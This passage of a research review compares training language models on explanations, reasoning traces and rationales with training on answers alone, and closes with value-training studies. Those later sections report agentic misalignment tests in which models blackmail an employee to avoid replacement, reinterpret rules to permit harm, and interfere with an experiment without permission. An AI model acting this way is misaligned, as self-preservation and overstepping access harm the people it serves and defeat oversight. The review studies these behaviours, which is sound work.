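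The second column depends on the choice of teachers. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 teachers of 27B and 9B, the average difference was less than 2 points in either direction for every Qwen student.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiments on the Qwen students with the published data and code, and added the students' scores from before fine-tuning. In most cases, fine-tuning had lowered the scores. A positive number in the table can therefore mean that long traces lowered scores less than short ones did, not that they raised them.

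The rerun also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, which was to mix data from strong and weak teachers. Li and colleagues had found that a 3B student scored 45.8 when trained on one part strong-teacher data to four parts weak-teacher data, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when trained on data from either teacher alone. But Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the mixed runs used batches ten times as large, and so made only a tenth as many updates. With equal batches, a 7B student did as well or better on MATH500 without the mixing. Training with fewer updates also did less damage in general, which makes the small batches in Luo and colleagues' experiments look more important.

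### Tasks on which training does help

Since the students were already good at maths, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which they had more to learn. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order or keeping track of objects that people swap. They chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained students of 0.5B to 7B parameters on up to about 150 problems per task. This time, most students improved.

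Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the advantage of short traces for small students largely disappeared. Short traces gave better results in the smallest students, with a lead that shrank or reversed in larger ones, on only two of the ten tasks where both kinds of trace reliably helped. They found the corresponding pattern for teacher size, with teachers of 14B and 72B, on eight of eleven tasks.

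A stronger teacher also solves more problems, so it supplies more training data. On a task about closing brackets, the 72B teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14B teacher 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to about 3 points. The benefit of a stronger teacher can therefore come mostly from the number of explanations it supplies rather than their quality.

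They also trained students on three tasks where the teachers' lead was just under 30 points. Two of these gave strikingly different results (all figures are percentages correct):

| Student | Arithmetic: before | Short traces | Long traces | Counting objects: before | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27 | 62 | 83 | 48 | 43 | 26 |
| 1.5B | 67 | 84 | 93 | 56 | 51 | 44 |
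| 3B | 90 | 94 | 98 | 62 | 51 | 48 |
| 7B | 95 | 96 | 82 | 82 | 53 | 40 |

In arithmetic, long traces raised the smallest student's score by 56 points and lowered the largest student's by 13. In counting, they lowered every student's score, and the largest student's fell the most. These results are evidence against a simple rule that long traces are bad for small models and good for large ones. Each number comes from a single run on about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the differences here are much larger.

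### Reasoning compared with ordinary answers

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring *B* across model sizes in *When Does Reasoning Matter?* Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can answer with its reasoning turned on or off, so they had it answer 1.3 million general questions and 300,000 maths questions both ways. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on one version or the other and tested them on 12 benchmarks. At each size, the comparison holds the teacher, the questions and the student constant.

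After general training, students trained to reason usually did better, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On maths and open-ended general questions, a 3B student with reasoning came close to or matched a 14B student without it. The exception was general multiple-choice questions, where students below 1.5B did about as well or better with ordinary answers.

The maths training data showed more clearly where the benefit begins. Reasoning was ahead from about 1.5B parameters on maths tests, from 7B on general multiple-choice questions, and only at 14B on general open-ended questions. Traces thus became useful at larger model sizes when the test was further from the training data. This fits the idea that larger models carry more over to unfamiliar tests, although other differences between the tests could also be responsible.

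Even this experiment does not compare reasoning with answers alone, because the teacher still worked through maths problems in steps when its reasoning was switched off. For one problem about a limit, its answer was 1,417 characters long without reasoning and 11,225 with it. For maths, Boizard and colleagues therefore measured what a long trace adds to a short worked solution. Both scores include the benefit of the first few steps, so the comparison does not measure that benefit, which could be larger.

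The benefit also looks smaller when computation is taken into account. A student that reasons needed about 7 times as much computation as one that gives ordinary answers on open-ended questions, and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice questions. At every model size, no other option gave better accuracy than ordinary answers for the same computation. Reasoning became competitive only as models grew, most clearly above 7B parameters. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer working with small models would often do better to train a somewhat larger model on ordinary answers.

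Boizard and colleagues also found that longer answers were more often wrong. Error accumulation would predict this, but hard questions may well produce both long answers and mistakes. When the researchers cut answers off at a fixed length to save computation, accuracy fell substantially, so at least some of the long answers would have been right if completed.

### How much of the effect is really about size?

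Together, the experiments on maths suggest that whether a student model needs short solutions depends as much on the amount of training data as on the size of the model. This is a narrower claim than the now common view that small students need short solutions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists that view among the results of earlier work, along with the finding that even a little long-trace data harms small students.

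| Experiment | Long traces in training | Compared with | Qwen2.5 students for which long traces were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | about 5,400 | Short traces | 7B and above |
| Luo and colleagues | 8,000 | No further training | None |
| Luo and colleagues | 32,000 | No further training | 1.5B and 14B, among others |
| Luo and colleagues | 220,000 | No further training | Still not 0.5B |
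| Boizard and colleagues | 300,000, all maths | Ordinary answers | About 1.5B and above |
| Boizard and colleagues | 1.3 million, general | Ordinary answers | All sizes, on open-ended maths |

The comparisons differ, so the table gives only a rough pattern. But the smallest model size at which long traces are useful seems to fall as the number of traces grows, and the curves of Luo and colleagues show the same trend within a single experiment. The third hypothesis about size predicts this if practice makes each step more reliable. Long traces could therefore help a 1.5B model in a study with a million traces but not in one with 8,000.

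The 1.5B model's recovery also rules out a fixed limit on what it can learn as the main cause of its early losses. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) describes such a limit in a simplified mathematical model, where a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent, and more data of the same kind would not help with the rest. The 0.5B model might have reached such a limit in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but its gain after 1.3 million general examples suggests that it had not, at least for maths.

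The larger models in a family usually know more as well, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from that of knowledge. Li and colleagues separated the two by comparing a general 1.5B model with a 1.5B model specialised in maths. The specialised model lost much less from long traces and gained more from a strong teacher. Some of the apparent effect of size in the curves may therefore come from knowledge of the subject, which a developer could add without making the model larger. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that small models that already reason may also fail because they lack information that further thinking would not recover, rather than because they are poor at revising their reasoning.

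The second hypothesis, that larger models need explanations less because they can already infer the reason, fits only some of these results. The benefit mostly grew with model size in Boizard and colleagues' experiments. It shrank in Kajitsuka and colleagues' arithmetic task, but there the 7B student already scored 95% and had almost no room to improve. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that prompting with worked steps more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K but did little or nothing for single-step problems. A smaller benefit for larger models may therefore reflect an easy test more than an ability to infer the reason.

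The first hypothesis, that larger models apply explanations better, is harder to judge. If it were true, the benefit would rise with size, but the same would happen if larger models were just better at writing long solutions without mistakes. Separating the two would require training models of several sizes on explanations that they do not need to reproduce before answering, such as rationales placed after the answer. None of these training experiments did so. When Wei and colleagues placed the steps after the answer in their prompts, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, even in models with 137B and 540B parameters, but results from eight examples in a prompt are weak evidence about the effect of training on thousands.

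The harm that long traces do to small models is therefore weak evidence about explanations of values. An assistant trained on documents about honest record-keeping, or on refusals followed by a reason, does not have to write thousands of tokens before it declines to change a boiler reading. It may still fail to connect the principle with the action, but it does not have to complete a long calculation correctly first.

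## Does the benefit shrink as training examples accumulate?

More training examples can increase the benefit of explanations, reduce it or leave it about the same. In the experiments so far, the benefit grew on a task that models could not learn from answers alone, and it was small or negative on tasks they learned well from answers. But few studies plot learning curves for training both with and without explanations, and the number of passes through the data can change the shape of either curve.

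### When answers alone are not enough

Ballout and colleagues found a benefit that grew with the amount of data. Their list-arithmetic problems nest four operations: minimum, maximum, median and modular sum, which adds the numbers and keeps only the last digit. A short problem is

MIN(5, 20, MAX(12, 26, MED(1, 23, SUM(15, 27, 1))))

An unexplained training example gives only the answer, 5. An explained one works outwards from the innermost brackets:

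1. SUM: 15 + 27 + 1 = 43, so the result is 3.
2. MED: the median of 1, 3 and 23 is 3.
3. MAX: the largest of 12, 26 and 3 is 26.
4. MIN: the smallest of 5, 20 and 26 is 5.

The problems in the dataset are three to six times as long. T5-Large, a model with 770M parameters, gave these results with medium-length explanations:

| Training examples | Answers only | With explanations | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
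| 2,000 | 44.9% | 66.1% | 21.2 points |
| 98,000 | 65.9% | 99.5% | 33.6 points |

The model learned as much from 2,000 explained examples as from 98,000 unexplained ones, a data-equivalence factor of about 49. Both curves had levelled off by the end, so more unexplained examples would probably never have brought the model near 99.5%.

The main obstacle was modular sum. On problems that used only this operation, models of every size scored about 11% without explanations, even after 100 passes through the training data, while guessing one of the ten digits would score 10%. Models probably fail because they can't learn this operation gradually. A model can get many maximum problems right by picking any large number, and then refine that rule. But in modular sum, a rule that ignores even one number does no better than guessing, since changing 27 to 28 in the example changes the sum's last digit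 from 3 to 4. Explanations show the result of each small addition, so the model can learn each addition separately. With medium explanations, T5-Large scored 99.1% on the same problems.

In the earlier formula, explanations lowered the error floor from about 34% to below 1%. With 2,000 examples, the model trained with explanations was still 33 points above its floor, while the model trained without them was 21 points above its own, so the model trained with explanations had more to gain from further data. Some of the benefit may come from writing out the steps during the test, but Ballout and colleagues did not test a model that had learned from the steps and then answered directly.

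They also trained four model sizes on all 98,000 examples:

| Model size | Answers only | Short explanations | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 65.1% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| 220M | 65.3% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 770M | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2.7B | 65.8% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

The smallest model (60M) needed long explanations, while the others gained over 30 points from any kind. A short explanation gives only the result of each operation, such as "SUM, 3", so the model has to do the addition in one step. The 60M model could not learn this. On problems with only modular sums, it scored 11.3% with short explanations and 75.7% with long ones, while the 220M model reached 98.1% with short ones. An explanation therefore has to break the task into steps that the model being trained can learn.

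The explanations also helped with problems longer than those in training, where T5-Large scored 91.2% with them and 63.5% without. But a low score without explanations does not guarantee that explanations will raise it much. When models trained on numbers from 0 to 9 were tested on numbers up to 29, the 2.7B model scored 31.6% with explanations and 30.4% without.

### Large savings in data, small gains in accuracy

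The list problems are artificial, and models can learn many ordinary language tasks fairly well from answers alone. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) tested four such tasks in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. The 540B-parameter PaLM model wrote rationales, and a 220M-parameter T5 model learned from them. A marker at the start of each input indicated whether the T5 model should produce the answer or the rationale. After training, it was used to produce only the answer.

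In two of the datasets, e-SNLI and ANLI, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. CQA tests common sense, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | Share of the data that sufficed, with rationales, to beat answers alone on all of it | Accuracy on all the data, answers only | With rationales | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 12.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 1.1 points |
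| ANLI | 25% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 6.0 points |
| CQA | 75% | 62.2% | 63.3% | 1.1 points |
| SVAMP | 80% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 2.9 points |

Training on explanations gave the same benefit on e-SNLI and CQA, but the data-equivalence factor, which is how many times more data the model would need to match that benefit without explanations, was more than 8 on e-SNLI and only about 1.3 on CQA. When a learning curve is almost flat, as it is on e-SNLI, even a one-point gain takes a lot of extra data to match. Saving seven eighths of the data is valuable if labels are expensive, but it doesn't mean the model became much better.

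The model did better when trained with rationales at every amount of data that Hsieh and colleagues tried. On e-SNLI, the benefit probably shrank as the data grew. With rationales, an eighth of the data already gave more than 88.4% accuracy, so the other seven eighths added at most 1.1 points. The model trained without rationales seems likely to have gained more than that from the same extra data, which would have narrowed the gap.

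The gains depended on the content of the rationales and how the model used them. When a 20B model wrote the rationales instead of PaLM, the benefit fell from 6.0 to 4.6 points on ANLI and from 2.9 to 0.4 on SVAMP. The 220M model also benefited less when it had to write a rationale before each answer, gaining half a point or less on e-SNLI and SVAMP and losing up to 0.8 points on the other two datasets.

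### Preferences that examples leave unexplained

A larger benefit can last if examples do not show what makes an answer good. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, studied training on preferences. Each example is a request with two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. They also trained the model to explain why one response is better. As in the experiments of Hsieh and colleagues, the model does not need to write these explanations when it is used.

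In one study, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 to 12,000 preference pairs, either with rationales it had written itself or without any. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. On one dataset, Orca, the model trained without rationales won about 60% of comparisons after 9,000 pairs and then levelled off. The model trained with rationales reached 60% after 3,000 pairs and went on to exceed 66%. The data-equivalence factor was therefore about 3 at a 60% win rate, but no amount of data without rationales within the tested range matched the higher win rates.

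The mathematical analysis by Just and colleagues would not lead us to expect this lasting difference. They derived bounds, for training with and without rationales, on how much worse a model predicts preferences for new pairs than for its training pairs. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training pairs, and the bound with rationales is smaller under certain conditions. If the other terms in the bounds stay fixed, rationales are worth a constant multiple of the data, and their benefit fades as *n* grows. The measured curves look more like those for a lowered floor, at least up to 12,000 pairs. However, the bounds concern how well a model predicts preferences, while the experiment measured response quality.

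The difference probably lasts because a marked pair does not include the reason one response is better. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the better responses are also longer, averaging 1,305 characters against 1,124, so a model could learn to be more helpful or just to write more. Ordinary training on this dataset eventually made the model worse as the number of pairs grew, and Just and colleagues suggest that the model was exploiting length. When it was trained with rationales, its responses were about 37% shorter. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which each refusal slightly favoured the wrong rule, so thousands of refusals made the problem worse.

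Length can't fully explain the benefit, because the better responses in Orca are shorter than the worse ones, yet the model trained without rationales wrote responses more than five times as long as the model trained with them. The rationales often praised clarity and conciseness. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general preference for short answers, which GPT-4o may have shared, rather than from the reasons for particular choices. Consistent with this, general rationales improved the model sooner than detailed ones.

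Just and colleagues also shuffled the rationales, so that each pair came with a rationale written for a different pair. The model trained on these lost 99% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. But losing so often suggests that the shuffled rationales harmed the model, so this comparison does not show how much a neutral control would have gained.

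### One levelling curve is not enough

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, plotted performance against the number of reasoning traces, but not against the number of unexplained answers. Their traces came from SQuAD-v2, a set of questions about short passages, some of which the passage does not answer. They tested the models on BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. If the passage doesn't settle the question, the correct response is to say so. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results (percentages correct):

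| Training data | Age questions | Religion questions | Nationality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the traces | 83.0 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 40% | 83.6 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| 60% | 84.0 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| 80% | 84.3 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| 100% | 84.5 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| Answers only, one run | 67.6 | 65.8 | 70.1 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the gains level off after about 40% of the data, but the scores are almost flat from 20%, apart from a slow rise on the questions about age. With all the data, models trained on the traces scored 17 to 25 points higher than those trained on answers alone, which is a large benefit on a test so unlike the training material. But without an answer-only curve, we can't tell whether the benefit had also levelled off. It shrank as data accumulated if the answer-only model would have scored 55% with a fifth of the data, but hardly changed if that score would have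 been 68%.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, provide one data point from a related task. They trained models to assess several retrieved documents, which may contradict each other, before answering or declining to answer. With only 943 examples and minimal instructions in the prompt, training on traces gave better results than training on answers alone on all four of their measures. This shows a benefit with little data, but not whether it would last as examples accumulate.

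### Tasks on which explanations do harm

Training on rationales can also lower accuracy when there are thousands of examples. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama 2 on 18 tasks, with 20,000 examples of each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, which came before the answers. Adding them lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. Rationales raised accuracy by 50.9 points on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and by more than 40 points on each of the other three maths sets. They lowered it by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on CR, which asks whether a review is positive or negative.

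The researchers attribute this pattern to difficulty. When they measured difficulty by the accuracy of a model trained only on answers, they fitted the line

benefit = 0.67 − 0.80 × accuracy with answers alone

The published equation omits the minus sign that the trend requires. The line predicts that explanations add 51 points when training on answers alone gives 20%, and subtract 9 points when it gives 95%. The predicted benefit is zero at about 84%.

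The correlation of 0.93 behind this line overstates the evidence, because the benefit is calculated by subtracting the answer-only accuracy. It would therefore tend to fall as that accuracy rises even if the two models' scores were unrelated. A better test uses the length of the reasoning that untuned Llama 2 writes for each task, on the assumption that harder tasks need longer reasoning. This length correlated with the benefit at 0.71, but the length of GPT-3.5's reasoning did not correlate with the benefit. Difficulty probably matters, but it predicts the benefit less precisely than the line suggests.

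The content of the rationales caused the harm. On three tasks, the researchers replaced each rationale with a string of meaningless markers as long as the average rationale for that task, and the harm disappeared. They also examined 100 cases in which the model with rationales was wrong and the answer-only model was right. In 75 the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it restated the question. One news item reported that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, had postponed a conference. The model's rationale described this as a company's decision, and the model classified the item as business, but the dataset's label was science and technology. Either answer is defensible. A model can learn from examples which label the dataset uses, but general reasoning about the article doesn't help.

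Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggest that an explanation is useful if it provides knowledge the model lacks, or shows which task to perform, and the model could not have inferred this on its own. Otherwise, it might add nothing. Their example is a question about how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie, with the answer "about 8 hours". The explanation gives the road distance (400 km) and the driving speed (50 km/h). A model might not have learned the distance, and the question does not indicate that the journey is by car.

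They tested this with an artificial task on which models scored below 65% without explanations, while a model that could look up relevant explanations in the training data scored above 95%. The same method did not improve results on three existing datasets, including e-SNLI. Looking up explanations differs from learning to write them, but the small gain that Hsieh and colleagues found on e-SNLI is consistent with the idea that the dataset contains little that needs explaining.

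The condition fits the earlier argument that the benefit shrinks as more examples teach the model what explanations otherwise would. It is less certain that the benefit would eventually become negative, because the 84% threshold comes from comparing different tasks with the same amount of data, not from following one task as its data grew.

### How repetition changes the curve

All these comparisons use the number of examples to measure how much a model has trained, which can be a poor measure for reasoning traces. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long traces, keeping the number of parameter updates at about 51,200, with one trace per update. They averaged accuracy over GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of a mathematics competition. The average was 17.2% after one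 pass over 51,200 traces and 38.4% after 128 passes over 400 traces.

Much of the difference comes from how often the model finishes its answer. After a single pass over the largest dataset, only 24% of its attempts finished within the 30,000-token limit, and an unfinished attempt has no answer to score. After 32 passes over a smaller set, 89% finished. Too much repetition can also lower the score. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes over 6,400 traces, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128 passes over 400 traces.

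A second set of experiments, on maths traces written by an 8B model, shows how the same data can produce a falling curve or a rising one:

| What stays the same | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 updates | 400 traces, 16 passes: 26.1% | 6,400 traces, 1 pass: 10.6% | −15.5 points |
| 16 passes | 400 traces: 26.1% | 1,600 traces: 35.5% | +9.4 points |
| 1 pass | 6,400 traces: 10.6% | 25,600 traces: 13.3% | +2.7 points |

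Accuracy falls as traces are added if the number of updates is fixed, but rises if the number of passes over the data is fixed. Neither result isolates the value of extra examples, because adding traces also reduces repetition in the first case and increases the number of updates in the second.

The quality of the traces matters too. When a 0.6B model wrote them, going from 400 to 1,600 traces at 16 passes made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%). Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on maths traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on those with right ones, and sometimes better. Kabra and colleagues found the opposite on reading comprehension, where a model trained only on traces with wrong answers scored 13% to 16%. The results may differ because a long mathematical trace can contain many sound steps before its mistake, while a short argument about a passage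 may contain little besides the mistake.

Kopiczko and colleagues did not train on answers alone, so their results do not show how repetition affects the benefit of explanations. Repetition could raise or lower the measured benefit, because a long trace and a one-word answer may require different numbers of passes. If one pass is enough to learn the answers but not the traces, a single-pass study will underestimate the benefit. A study with many passes could overestimate it if the answer-only model starts to memorise. The safest procedure is to find the best number of passes separately for each kind of training at each amount of data.

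*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* reports that tuning the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data reduced the performance loss on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points.

The growing benefit in list arithmetic may also be partly due to the number of updates. Ballout and colleagues made 30 passes over the data in their main experiment. If they did the same with the smaller dataset, the model had 49 times as many updates with 98,000 examples as with 2,000. More passes over the 2,000 explained examples might have raised the score above 66.1%, in which case the benefit would start larger and grow less. Extra updates are unlikely to account for the whole pattern, since every model scored about 65% without explanations, even with 98,000 examples.

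### Which tasks go with which curve?

The shape of the curve seems to depend on what a model still lacks after learning from answers, and on whether explanations supply it.

| What the model lacks after learning from answers | Example | Benefit of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that it cannot infer from the answers | List arithmetic | Grew from 21 to 34 points |
| The reason for a choice that fits several lessons | Preferred responses | Lasted up to 12,000 pairs, at 8 to 9 points of win rate |
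| Little, because the answers teach the task well | e-SNLI | 1 point with all the data, probably after shrinking |
| Little, and the reasoning often goes wrong | Matching questions in QQP | A loss of 5 to 9 points with 20,000 examples |

The large gains on school maths fit the first row, but they were measured with only one amount of data and could shrink with more. The last two rows are less certain because the shrinkage on e-SNLI is inferred from how little data was enough when training included rationales, and the QQP result also comes from only one amount of data.

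A developer can check part of this without writing explanations, by training on more and more answers and seeing whether accuracy levels off. If it levels off well below a perfect score, explanations could help where more answers would not, though this depends on their content, as the test with larger numbers showed. If accuracy is still rising, explanations may only speed up an improvement that more answers would also bring.

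## How many demonstrations can explained principles replace in value training?

The largest measured reduction in demonstrations for value training comes from a test of whether an AI agent will do harm to avoid being replaced. On this test, 32B models that had first trained on documents explaining a set of principles needed a tenth to a sixtieth as many demonstrations to reach a given result. But the documents added 41 million tokens of training and stated rules as well as reasons, so the reduction does not measure the effect of explanation alone.

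### The agentic misalignment test

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading and sending email. Agentic misalignment is when an agent chooses a harmful act to protect its own existence or goals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 tests in which models from across the industry took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

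The email agent described earlier, which learns that it may be replaced, comes from these tests. In a blackmail scenario that Kutasov and colleagues quote from, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. An employee called Kyle is going to wipe the model, and the emails reveal that he is having an affair. One model that chose blackmail called it an "ethical gray area" but reasoned that the stakes were high. After training on conversations about ethical dilemmas, a model in the same scenario considered five options and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had the right to decide.

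The score is the share of runs in which the model does harm, so a lower score is better.

### Midtraining on a model spec

Li and colleagues measured the savings with a method they call model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. The method has four steps:

1. Write a spec that gives the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
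2. Have a language model write many varied documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the model on those documents.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

The first test used the ambiguous cheese preferences described earlier. One spec explained them by a liking for affordable things, and another by a liking for American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on documents about a different spec, then on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

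For the agentic misalignment test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations that followed the spec, in versions with and without a reasoning trace. The two 32B models could already follow instructions, so the documents came later in training than in the cheese experiment.

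Baines and colleagues later ran the test again on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did harm, with reasoning traces in the demonstrations:

| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations only | Documents, then demonstrations | Benefit of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, first report | 68% | 48% | 5% | 43 points |
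| Qwen2.5-32B, measured again | 67.4% | 47.9% | 3.3% | 44.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, first report | 54% | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, measured again | 50.9% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 3.3 points |

Baines and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. Their Qwen2.5-32B did harm in 6% of runs when trained with the documents and 44% when trained without them, so the large benefit on that model does not depend on one lucky training run.

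The documents helped Qwen2.5-32B far more than Qwen3-32B, although the two models have the same number of parameters. Demonstrations alone had removed most of the harmful behaviour in Qwen3-32B, which left at most 14 points to gain, but less than a third of it in Qwen2.5-32B. Anyone comparing a small model from one family with a large model from the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

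Documents also reduced the need for reasoning traces. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without traces gave better results than training on demonstrations with traces but no documents. But the demonstrations were still needed, because models trained on documents alone did harm much more often than models trained on both.

### How the savings depend on the number of demonstrations

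Li and colleagues then trained the two models on between 1,250 and 80,000 demonstrations, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. At every number of demonstrations, the models also trained on the documents did harm less often. The data-equivalence factor was about 40 on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B it was about 60 when the demonstrations contained no reasoning traces and about 10 when they did. Reasoning traces are also a kind of explanation, which may be why the documents added less when the demonstrations included them.

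The largest number of demonstrations was only 64 times the smallest, so a factor of 60 can only come from comparing one of the smallest runs that used documents to one of the largest runs that didn't. Confirming the same factor at 10,000 demonstrations would take 600,000 demonstrations without explanations. The figures of 40 and 60 therefore apply to models that have seen few demonstrations, and the factor might be larger or smaller with more demonstrations.

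The curves also come from one seed and one model size. The main comparison at a fixed number of demonstrations used four seeds, so the evidence that the documents help is stronger than the evidence for any particular factor.

#### Did the benefit vanish, or did the test become too easy?

With reasoning traces and many demonstrations, Qwen3-32B did almost no harm whether or not it had trained on the documents, so the documents' benefit on this test fell to about zero. Li and colleagues say the documents may stop mattering when a model gets a lot of training in reasoning, or the test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference.

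We can't tell from the curves alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose adding the documents always has the same effect as using ten times as many demonstrations, and harm falls in proportion to 1/√*D*, as in the earlier example. When the model trained without documents does harm in 1% of runs, the model trained with them does harm in about 0.3%. Detecting that difference with a good chance of success would take roughly 2,200 runs of each model, and the two curves would appear to have met on a graph.

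Two models with similar scores on this test can behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the kind of training they recommend, reached zero on their agentic misalignment tests. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet's training data. The blackmail test could not have revealed this gap, though the gap may come from other differences between the two models rather than from explanations.

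A zero on the original test does not rule out other failures either. In one of the newer scenarios built by Lynch and colleagues, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and has the access to interfere with it. Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. That rate probably overstates how often such things would happen in normal use, because the researchers were looking for failures and developed the scenario partly on Opus 4.5. Still, harder tests are available, and running the 80,000-demonstration models on some of them would help settle whether the benefit had vanished.

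#### Do the savings survive counting the documents?

In tokens, the savings are much smaller and may not exist at all. If documents make 1,250 demonstrations as good as 75,000, they have replaced 73,750 demonstrations at a cost of 41 million tokens. The total amount of training text then falls only if the replaced demonstrations average more than about 560 tokens each. The same calculation for the other factors, also starting from 1,250 demonstrations, gives:

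| Data-equivalence factor | Demonstrations replaced | Average length above which total text falls |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 73,750 | 560 tokens |
| 40 | 48,750 | 840 tokens |
| 10 | 11,250 | 3,600 tokens |

Within the tested range, the documents never replaced as many as 80,000 demonstrations, so the break-even length is always above 41 million divided by 80,000, or about 510 tokens. Demonstrations with long reasoning traces might exceed that length, but short exchanges would not.

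Documents can still be worthwhile when a developer has no good demonstrations of the situations that matter most, or can reuse the same documents with many sets of demonstrations. Fewer documents might also have worked nearly as well, but this experiment used only one amount.

### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

The documents about self-preservation contained both rules and reasons, so a model could have improved just by learning the rules. To separate the effects of rules and reasons, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each one, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They also matched the amount of training text across the three.

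In the boiler example, a bare rule might be "Do not falsify safety records". A reason for it would be that people who work near the equipment rely on the records. Subrules might forbid changing pressure readings, backdating inspections and deleting entries from a maintenance log.

Both additions made the models do harm less often than the bare rules did. More detail can therefore improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations even without any explanation, so when explanations are compared with bare rules, part of their measured benefit may come from the added detail.

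Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules when Li and colleagues looked at how the models justified harmful actions. After training on bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule so that it permitted the harm, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. In the boiler example, a model might decide that a maintenance log doesn't count as a safety record. The rates were:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
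|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This comparison is a better measure of what explanation adds than the data curve, since all three models trained on the same amount of text about the same rules. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse was 18 points lower with reasons than with bare rules, and 10 points lower than with subrules. But Li and colleagues tested only one amount of data, so the comparison does not show whether more demonstrations would have eliminated the difference.

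In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found almost no advantage from adding a reason. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, on three constitutions that shared five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules. The second told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests, and told the model to avoid harm because "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI".

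The models learned these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But their behaviour differed little. On the agentic misalignment test, the third model acted harmfully about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. Each constitution had only one training run, so this small difference could be chance. The three models also behaved similarly after later training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

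The results may differ because some reasons were more useful than others. Knowing why fear of shutdown distorts judgement could help a model that is about to be shut down, but knowing that harm would damage America's reputation is less help in deciding whether something counts as harm. The studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation is a guess. But a developer cannot assume that every reason added to a rule will improve behaviour.

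### The cheese experiment on six models

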